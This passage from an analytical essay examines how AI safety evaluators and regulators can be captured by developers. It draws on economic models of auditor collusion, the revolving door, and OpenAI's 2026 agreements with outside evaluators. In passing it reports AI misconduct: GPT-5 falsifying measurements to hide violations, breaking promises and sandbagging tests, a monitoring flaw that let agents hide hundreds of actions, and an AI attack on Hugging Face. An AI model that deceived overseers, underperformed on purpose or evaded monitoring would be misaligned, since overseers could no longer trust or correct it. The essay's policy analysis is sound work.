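If the companies split revenue equally, Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. The researchers prove that such a range exists for any split that gives both companies some revenue, provided costs have this form. In an example where the companies bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.5 to 0.49, but it nearly doubles the general developer's profit and cuts the specialist's to zero.

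Stronger rules for both companies avoid the problem. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both wanted to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do the same. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, although a company could also ask because it expects the burden to fall on someone else.

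Enforcement in this model is always strict, with no lenient or corrupt officials. But lenient enforcement could have the same effect as a low standard if companies expect it. Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.6, which would raise safety to 0.6 if auditors applied it properly. If everyone knows auditors will pass any product above 0.4, the general developer can cut its spending just as it would under a legal minimum of 0.4. Safety then falls below the 0.5 the companies would have reached with no law.

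The danger is greatest for rules that apply only to companies that adapt AI for particular uses. The European, Californian and New York rules for the most capable models place duties directly on the companies that build them, so a lenient auditor under those rules is less likely to make the law worse than useless in this way. Bova and colleagues describe another way a law can become worse than useless. Captured regulation can act as a smokescreen, because decision makers who believe that someone is checking may not act when they most need to.

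## When the developer chooses, pays and admits its auditor

An auditor and a client can collude implicitly, without a bribe or an agreement, as long as both know who will decide on the next contract. Fines for bribery cannot stop this because there is no payment to discover.

### How leniency can arise without a deal

According to Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, for an auditor to collude with a client, she must expect to earn more from that client than she could elsewhere. The client must also be able to take those earnings away and credibly threaten to do so.

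In Acemoglu's model, a manager who fires the auditor for reporting that his project is bad needs a credible innocent explanation, because shareholders may otherwise guess the real reason. He can find one because the auditor also has other duties, such as detecting fraud inside the firm, and occasionally fails at them.

How shareholders interpret an auditor's dismissal depends on how they expect auditors to behave. Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of being good, an auditor has a 10 percent chance of failing at her other duties, and any bad news she has is an opinion she cannot prove. If shareholders expect auditors to be honest, one dismissal lowers their estimate of the project's chance of being good from 80 percent to about 29 percent, because the manager always fires an honest auditor who has bad news and rarely fires anyone else. A second dismissal lowers it below 4 percent.

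If shareholders expect auditors to hide bad news, they learn nothing from a dismissal. They assume the auditor failed at her other duties, and still put the chance at 80 percent. Their expectation therefore gives auditors a reason to keep quiet, because auditors know the manager can fire a frank one without penalty.

A manager gains nothing by firing an auditor over bad news if the replacement has to report before shareholders decide and will deliver the same news. Acemoglu finds that when replacements have to report by then, the same law and the same pay can produce either honest or lenient auditors, depending on what each auditor expects of the others.

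An auditor in the model can hide her opinions but not hard proof, so even a lenient auditor is of some use. For an AI evaluator, the log of an AI system attacking an outside server would be proof, while a judgement that a company's safeguards are too weak would be an opinion and much easier to soften.

AI developers rarely need to fire an evaluator, because their agreements often cover one model or last a few weeks. A developer can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and nobody outside will know whether the evaluator's last report was the reason.

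### When leniency pays

Acemoglu's comparison for the auditor can be reduced to a few terms. Let R be what she earns from the client each year beyond what she could earn elsewhere. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next year, and σ the chance that a satisfied client stays for another year. The relationship is then worth

V = R/(1 − δσ)

Let d be the chance that an honest report ends the relationship, x the chance that somebody exposes a lenient one, and P the penalty if that happens. A self-interested auditor is lenient when

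dV > xP

In Acemoglu's collusive outcome, the manager always fires a frank auditor, so d is 1. Setting d below 1 allows for clients that tolerate criticism.

Suppose an evaluator earns an extra $1 million a year from a developer, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, and a satisfied developer has a 90 percent chance of staying each year. The relationship is then worth about $6.9 million to the evaluator. If an honest report would certainly end it and a lenient one has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the penalty for exposure has to be about $138 million to keep the evaluator honest. If an honest report would end the relationship only one time in four, about $34 million is enough. If the penalty in the first case came ten years later, it would have to be about $230 million, because the evaluator gives less weight to distant losses.

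V does not have to be money. If an evaluator accepts no fee but badly wants to test the developer's next model, losing access takes the place of losing earnings.

Acemoglu expects competition between auditors to make collusion harder because it reduces R. But competition also raises d, because a dissatisfied client can switch to another auditor. Where auditors cannot compete on price, R may stay high, and more competition could then make auditors more lenient.

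### Evidence from industries where clients pay

Vehicle emissions testing is a good place to look for this effect, because drivers choose the garage that tests their car and governments often restrict what it may charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study was not an experiment, so differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the gap in pass rates. But the lost customers show that garages had a financial reason to pass cars, and that competition strengthened it.

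Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis followed a similar pattern and did much more damage. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating of AAA, the bank went to a more compliant agency.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the results of the rating agency's own model. The agency often rated a larger part of a CDO AAA than its model supported. On average, the AAA parts had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating, three grades lower. CDOs whose AAA parts exceeded the model's by more later suffered more severe downgrades.

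This shows that the ratings were too generous, but the agencies could have been generous by mistake. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests the incentive more directly by examining ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's as a third agency, Fitch, gained business. The older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. Competition would make agencies more afraid of losing clients, but it would not obviously lead them to make more honest mistakes.

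Scholl, who opposes a market of AI auditors, attributes the rating agencies' behaviour to timing. They lost business at once if they refused a rating, while any penalty came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten their survival.

The evidence from accounting is more mixed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which hid large debts and collapsed in 2001. According to Enron's proxy statement, it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. This fits Acemoglu's warning about auditors with several duties, but one scandal cannot show that the fees caused the audit failure. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) made a broader comparison and found that auditors who earned more from a client's other work were no less willing to warn that the client might go out of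 business. The three researchers think lawsuits and the fear of a damaged reputation kept the auditors honest.

The different results make sense if the chance of being found out matters as much as fees. When a company goes bankrupt, people can see whether its auditor gave any warning, but they can't trace a city's dirty air to the garage that passed a particular car. An AI evaluator's omission might come to light quickly if a released model caused an obvious accident, but it could stay hidden for years if it concerned a dangerous ability that nobody misused in that time.

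Penalties after exposure can also be small. Andersen lost its customers after Enron's collapse, but Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the expected cost of such a fine is about $37,000, far less than a valuable client is worth.

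### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, so each company still picks its evaluator and negotiates the terms. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced that November that it had reached agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro.

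Some of the best-known evaluators refuse payment from the companies they evaluate. METR's policy is to accept only free use of the companies' models, which would also rule out a fee from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, accepts no payment for its current work at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI generally offers its assessors compensation, so these organisations are probably giving up money.

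An auditor that refuses a developer's fees can still have other ties to it. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. Anthropic gave Accenture's evaluators employee-like access, which is more than independent evaluators usually get, but Accenture also works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this relationship. Like Andersen, Accenture could lose business in one role if it upset its client in the other, although nothing suggests that this risk has affected its work.

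A developer might even buy its evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. That counts in its favour, but no audit fee comes close to $5 billion, and its owners could still change their minds.

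### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire much less, though their staff can work inside OpenAI and examine material that outsiders seldom see, such as unreleased models and training records.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
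|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Nothing published on models used only inside OpenAI |
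| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Transluce, its staff get six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI has to approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI.

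Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. The first assessment ends in mid-January, so Transluce could be writing its report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next time. METR is in a similar position, because OpenAI has only provisionally agreed to let it test the company's monitoring system again, and the two still have to agree on the scope. These plans give both evaluators something to lose, which is the first of Acemoglu's conditions, but they do not show that either will write a softer report.

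Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. But they can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects to this restriction because employees help evaluators find what they have missed. She adds that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages.

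OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for evaluators who work inside a company, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator.

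The scope of an audit may matter more than the auditor's access. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although breaking a published safety framework is one of the few things that American state laws punish. The four evaluators also examine mostly different things. If METR left something out of its report on the training run, perhaps nobody else could report it, so OpenAI would have more to gain from METR's silence. In a letter reported by Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggested giving several organisations the same access as a company's own safety staff. In Acemoglu's model, such overlap can make it pointless to drop a frank auditor.

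### Who decides what the public reads

A developer that can edit its evaluator's report has less need for a lenient evaluator. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer to test how well the company monitors its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. OpenAI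 told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected it.

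OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Without that evidence, readers have to trust Apollo instead of checking for themselves, and OpenAI can dispute a conclusion whose basis the public hasn't seen. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers then learn only that something is missing.

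Transluce cannot publish its results for internal models, which leaves a larger gap. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, so a model can do harm before its release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which may act on them. But the committee is part of the organisation Transluce is examining, and the public will have to rely on the committee's judgement.

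### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had played an important part in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which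 he denies doing.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors.

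The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can be safe only by telling evaluators less. Even an evaluator with no wish to please OpenAI could then miss problems that a frank employee would have pointed out.

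The three researchers have also criticised the November agreements, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had promised far more.

### What is known about influence so far

OpenAI's control over publication and access is well documented because the evaluators have disclosed much of it. OpenAI narrowed METR's assignment, approved METR's post and kept most of the 61-page report private. These direct restrictions would have the same effect on an evaluator that didn't care about future business.

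The evidence for implicit collusion is much weaker. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's account of evaluators guarding their access is the most direct, and it closely matches Acemoglu's model. But she was relaying what unnamed evaluators had told her. She did not identify a softened report, and she asked what evaluators might be leaving out. METR has disclosed that free access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, but it has not said that it acted on that incentive.

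The methods that revealed leniency in emissions testing would be hard to apply here. Researchers could compare thousands of garages that tested similar cars, but only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and each new model differs from the last. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels which of METR's evaluations involved the developer. METR mostly worked in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic when evaluating their models, but it tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement. A difference in tone between the two groups of evaluations could easily reflect differences between the models. A better test would give the same model to two evaluators, only one of which hoped to work with the developer again.

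### Whether reputation, donors and mission are enough

Evaluators can reply that the comparison with rating agencies is unfair. A rating agency could make a lot of money from lenient ratings, whereas a nonprofit evaluator relies on donations, exists to make AI safer and would be useless without its reputation for honesty.

Their record gives this reply some support. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that the model falsified measurements to hide regulatory violations from auditors, broke explicit promises and deliberately underperformed in tests to avoid losing abilities. More than a year later, OpenAI gave Apollo Research four months inside the company. METR helped to reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR. A frank report therefore does not always end the relationship, so d is well below 1 for findings of this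 kind.

Developers have reasons to tolerate criticism. OpenAI wants outside assessments to reassure the public, which they wouldn't do if the evaluator never found fault. Dropping METR after the Hugging Face investigation would also have looked suspicious, much as firing an auditor looks suspicious to shareholders who expect auditors to be honest.

But these findings did relatively little harm to OpenAI. Apollo found that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than the earlier model o3, and OpenAI included Apollo's work in its own report on the model. A finding that delayed a release by three months might cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and its tolerance for milder criticism is weak evidence of how it would respond. A developer can also punish an evaluator without dropping it, by offering a narrower assignment next time. METR did get a narrower assignment than it proposed in November,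 although there is no evidence that this was a punishment.

Reputation can also favor lax auditors. Scholl suggests that some companies buying AI products may prefer auditors who demand little, because the companies don't bear the full cost of an accident. An auditor known for speed and low prices would then attract more business than one known for being strict. The danger is greater for the commercial firms that might enter a licensed market than for METR or Transluce, which depend less on paying clients.

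Evaluators funded by donations don't have to worry about losing a developer's fee, and a shared fund that paid evaluators on developers' behalf could free commercial firms from that worry too. But both kinds of evaluator would still value access to the developer's models. If donors support an evaluator partly because it can test models that nobody else outside the company has seen, losing access could also reduce its donations.

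An evaluator that sincerely cares about safety is less willing to mislead the public, but it also values its access to developers more. Suppose it expects to carry out 20 more tests at a developer, each with a 5 percent chance of catching a serious fault that everybody else would miss. If it keeps its access, it will catch one such fault on average. A blunt report that lowered its chance of keeping that access by 30 percentage points would mean it caught 0.3 fewer faults on average. If softer wording would lower the chance that the developer fixes the present fault by only 20 points, it would leave an average of 0.2 more faults unfixed. An evaluator that cared only about safety would therefore choose the softer wording.

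This calculation leaves out the damage to trust. If evaluators reason this way and readers know it, a favourable report no longer reassures anyone, and the 20 later tests are worth less. That gives any single evaluator only a weak reason to be blunt, because much of the loss of trust would affect other evaluators.

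## Jobs, contracts and politics as inducements to public regulators

A public agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, as a private evaluator might, but its officials may still hope for jobs in the industry, own shares in it, or answer to politicians who want its support. The government may also be one of a developer's largest customers, which gives it reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient or harsh.

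### How an industry captures its regulator

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it is usually designed for their benefit. In his account, a political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers in exchange for favourable rules. Industries tend to win because each company has far more at stake than each citizen. Suppose a lenient AI rule is worth $100 million to each of five developers and costs each of 300 million people $2. The rule does more harm than good, but only the developers will hire lobbyists.

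ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts Stigler's core argument but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree, because recent evidence doesn't support the older view that powerful companies inevitably get their way.

Stigler treats the government as a single seller of rules. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) divides it into a legislature and an agency, which together with the regulated company form the three tiers of Tirole's earlier model. The legislature wants good regulation but doesn't know whether the company's costs are high or low, and the agency sometimes obtains proof that they are low. The company earns extra profit while the legislature remains unsure, so it will pay the agency up to that amount to hide the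 proof. The legislature can reward the agency for revealing the proof, or change the rules so that the company gains less from hiding it. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews both approaches, along with models of job offers and coercive pressure.

Suppose a safety law gives developers extra time whenever a safeguard is hard to build. A developer that could build it quickly then benefits if the agency pretends the work is hard. A fixed deadline removes that benefit, though it will sometimes be too short for a developer with real difficulties.

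### Why a future job can make an official stricter

Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid job after leaving office as an implicit bribe.

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, shows that the prospect of a job at a regulated company can also make an official stricter. The effect depends on why companies hire former officials. As deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, an official in Che's model can spend her time building technical expertise or connections. If companies hire officials for their expertise, she studies the subject, which also makes her a better regulator. If they hire officials for their connections or to repay favours, she has a reason to network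 instead of enforcing the rules, or to go easy on a likely employer.

Che also considers employers who can't observe an official's ability and judge it by her results. The official then works harder on her cases to look able. The agency loses its best officials, but it can still do better by allowing them to leave, because the hope of leaving makes them work harder while they are there.

Che argues that even collusion can help the public. An official who might take bribes has a reason to look for violations, and she reports those for which she and the violator can't agree on a bribe. For example, an official on a flat wage might find 10 percent of violations and report them all. If she could take bribes, she might look harder and find 50 percent. If three in ten negotiations failed, she would report 15 percent of all violations, and another 35 percent of violators would pay a bribe. This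 benefit depends on negotiations often failing and on bribes being expensive, but an AI developer's favours often cost it little.

The number of possible employers also affects whether strictness helps an official's job prospects, as a simple comparison outside Che's model suggests. Suppose a strict report lowers her chance of a job offer from the company concerned by 20 percentage points but raises her chance with every other employer. With 40 possible employers, she can expect more offers overall if her chance with each of the other 39 rises by slightly more than half a point. If the only possible employers are five AI developers, her chance with each of the other four has to rise by more than five points. If those four also dislike strict testers, being strict won't bring her more offers.

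### What studies of the revolving door found

The best-known evidence for Che's optimistic case comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in a lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

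Some outcomes were weaker for such lawyers if they worked in Washington or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it leaves out the simplest favour an official can do for a company, which is not to bring a case. In *Revolving Regulators*, the watchdog group POGO notes that the SEC's inspector general identified instances in which the revolving door appeared to help companies avoid enforcement, including the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

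Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found more leniency when they looked across the federal government. Federal employees whose salary exceeded a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) are barred for a year after leaving from contacting their former agency about its business. In the records of 22 million employees, the economists found suspiciously many salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of the staff at these agencies accept about $6,400 less in pay to avoid the restriction. These agencies also impose fewer rules and less paperwork, although they may differ from other agencies in other ways.

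The SEC provides a better test because it was exempt from the restriction until 2013. After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse prospects outside government, and they became more active in enforcement. This is compatible with the toughness that deHaan and colleagues found, since a lawyer who hopes for a job could pursue fewer cases but fight them hard.

The most detailed evidence of leniency concerns patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than one million American patent applications. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. They also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more to other firms in their future employer's ZIP code, where they might also have hoped to work. Patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents,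 which suggests lower quality. Because the patent office assigns applications almost at random, the higher grant rates probably did not result from examiners choosing easy applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the pattern doesn't require any explicit agreement.

The different results fit Che's distinction. An SEC lawyer's victories are public, and a law firm can sell her skill to any client. A patent examiner's decisions get little scrutiny, and the future employer is often a firm that wants favourable decisions. Officials who test AI models are closer to the examiners, because their most likely employers are the companies they test and much of the work is confidential. But AI testing also requires rare technical skills, and an official who finds a fault that a developer's own staff missed has shown that she has them.

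Investors expect companies to benefit from hiring former regulators. According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, when financial firms announced such hires between 2001 and 2015, their shares outperformed their industry's by an average of 0.6 percent. The benefit could come from expertise or from favourable treatment, and the share price isn't enough to tell which.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate three changes to the federal rules.

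| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance that a lenient official is caught | −50% | −4.1% |

Longer restrictions achieve little, partly because officials can stay below the salary threshold. For each potential recruit deterred, better detection reduces leniency about three times as much as longer restrictions do. This is discouraging for AI, where leniency may be hard to detect because it may be a softer judgement that nobody can check.

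### Moves between AI companies and government

An AI company could offer a government tester more than a patent firm offers an examiner. A tester who left a $170,000 government salary for $1 million a year at a developer would earn about $2.5 million more over three years. The developer would lose nothing by hiring the tester if the tester's skills were worth the salary.

The clearest recent move went in the other direction, from AI developers to government. Collin Burns, who had also worked at OpenAI, reportedly lost the top job at the US testing agency CAISI over his past work for Anthropic. He left in less than a week, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, cites a milder account from a Commerce Department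 official, who thanked Burns and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

Former industry staff might favour their old colleagues, but the evidence is divided. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes later research which found that industry connections weakened the SEC's reviews of company filings. Toynbee, one of the researchers, points out that people from industry also know where the highest risks are. An agency that refuses to hire them may have to ask the companies for that knowledge.

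The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleges that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to President Biden, and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. It says the staff then pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Some critics call this a conflict of interest. But people who worry about AI risk may fund such nonprofits, invest in Anthropic and favour regulation because of that worry, so the shared views don't show that anyone's interests influenced policy.

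Companies also recruit people with experience in public institutions. The Information reported in August 2026 that a former justice of California's Supreme Court had joined Anthropic as chief global affairs officer. None of these moves is evidence that an official treated a developer leniently.

### Officials who own part of the industry

An official with shares in AI companies gains from lenient rules even if no company offers anything. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. According to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Ethics waivers let him work on AI policy anyway, and he helped shape an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

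Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that would let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars at considerable cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. He did sell his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI.

Sacks has since left that post and become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will carry out a government study of AI risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he has recently backed AI executives' warnings and the idea of slowing development, which doesn't fit a simple account of an investor protecting his returns.

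Jay Clayton, who has led the White House's new Super Intelligence Force since October 2026, used to sit on the board of Apollo Global Management, a private equity firm unrelated to the evaluator Apollo Research. Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* reports that the firm has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure. When Clayton became a federal prosecutor in 2025, he planned to keep his Apollo shares and recuse himself from cases that affected the company, according to Mint's *Trump’s Pick for Wall Street Prosecutor Will Keep Apollo Stock*. He may have sold them since, because the rules for higher political offices are stricter. But recusal works much better for a prosecutor than for an official whose decisions affect the whole AI industry.

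### Campaign money and political superiors

AI companies, executives and investors have also put money into American elections. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the state's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI regulation.

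Such spending can influence enforcement even if none of the money goes to enforcers. A legislator who sees a colleague become a target has a reason to support lower fines or a smaller budget for the agency. An amendment later cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90 percent, though that doesn't prove campaign money was the reason.

An agency's superiors may also want to promote AI while keeping it safe. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton says that the government will promote both the technology and its safety, as it did with aviation. The force's charter calls for addressing AI threats while preventing overregulation. Voters may well want both, and an elected government is entitled to weigh them. But an official who has to report a dangerous model to superiors responsible for keeping America ahead knows that they won't welcome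 the report, even without pressure from a developer.

CAISI shows how little protection a testing agency may have. Its second director of 2026, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, without a public explanation. According to NDTV, the White House also left the agency out of a new initiative on AI and cybersecurity, although assessing such risks is part of its job. An agency that fears being ignored or losing its director may soften its reports to remain useful to its superiors.

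### Agencies that test by invitation

CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Because its agreements with developers are voluntary, it has the same problem as a private evaluator that wants to be invited back. It doesn't need developers' fees, but it would lose much of its value if they stopped providing new models to test.

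CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it doesn't need the developer's goodwill for those because anyone can download the weights. But for an unreleased American model, a blunt report could make the developer less cooperative next time. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine a general-purpose model provider that refuses an evaluation.

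Developers may be reluctant to refuse even a voluntary test if the government can hurt them in other ways. This gives CAISI some of the bargaining power that private evaluators lack, but that power comes from the government's other roles and may not serve safety.

### When the government is also the customer

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe how much AI developers depend on the executive branch. The Pentagon signed agreements with four leading developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also controls export licences for chips. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases.

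Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how damaging a dispute with such a government can be. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users, as Fortune (2026) reported. The interruption lasted two weeks according to Fortune and nearly three according to NDTV. Fortune called both actions unprecedented and contrasted Anthropic's treatment with OpenAI's much easier relations with Washington.

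The government cited national security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after saying that Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns. The model may have been dangerous enough to justify the controls, but Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links them to a dispute involving the Pentagon. When a government is both an unhappy customer and a safety regulator, outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted because of the dispute or because of safety.

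This uncertainty weakens deterrence in the same way as framing does. Suppose that blocking a model costs its developer $1 billion. If the government cares only about safety, a developer that breaks the safety rules has a 60 percent chance of a block and a compliant one has none, so compliance saves a developer an expected $600 million. Now suppose the government also blocks companies it dislikes. A disliked developer has an 80 percent chance of a block if it breaks the rules and a 50 percent chance if it complies, so compliance saves it only $300 million. A favoured developer has a 10 percent chance if it breaks the rules and none if it complies, so compliance saves it $100 million. Both have less reason to obey the safety rules and more reason to spend money pleasing officials.

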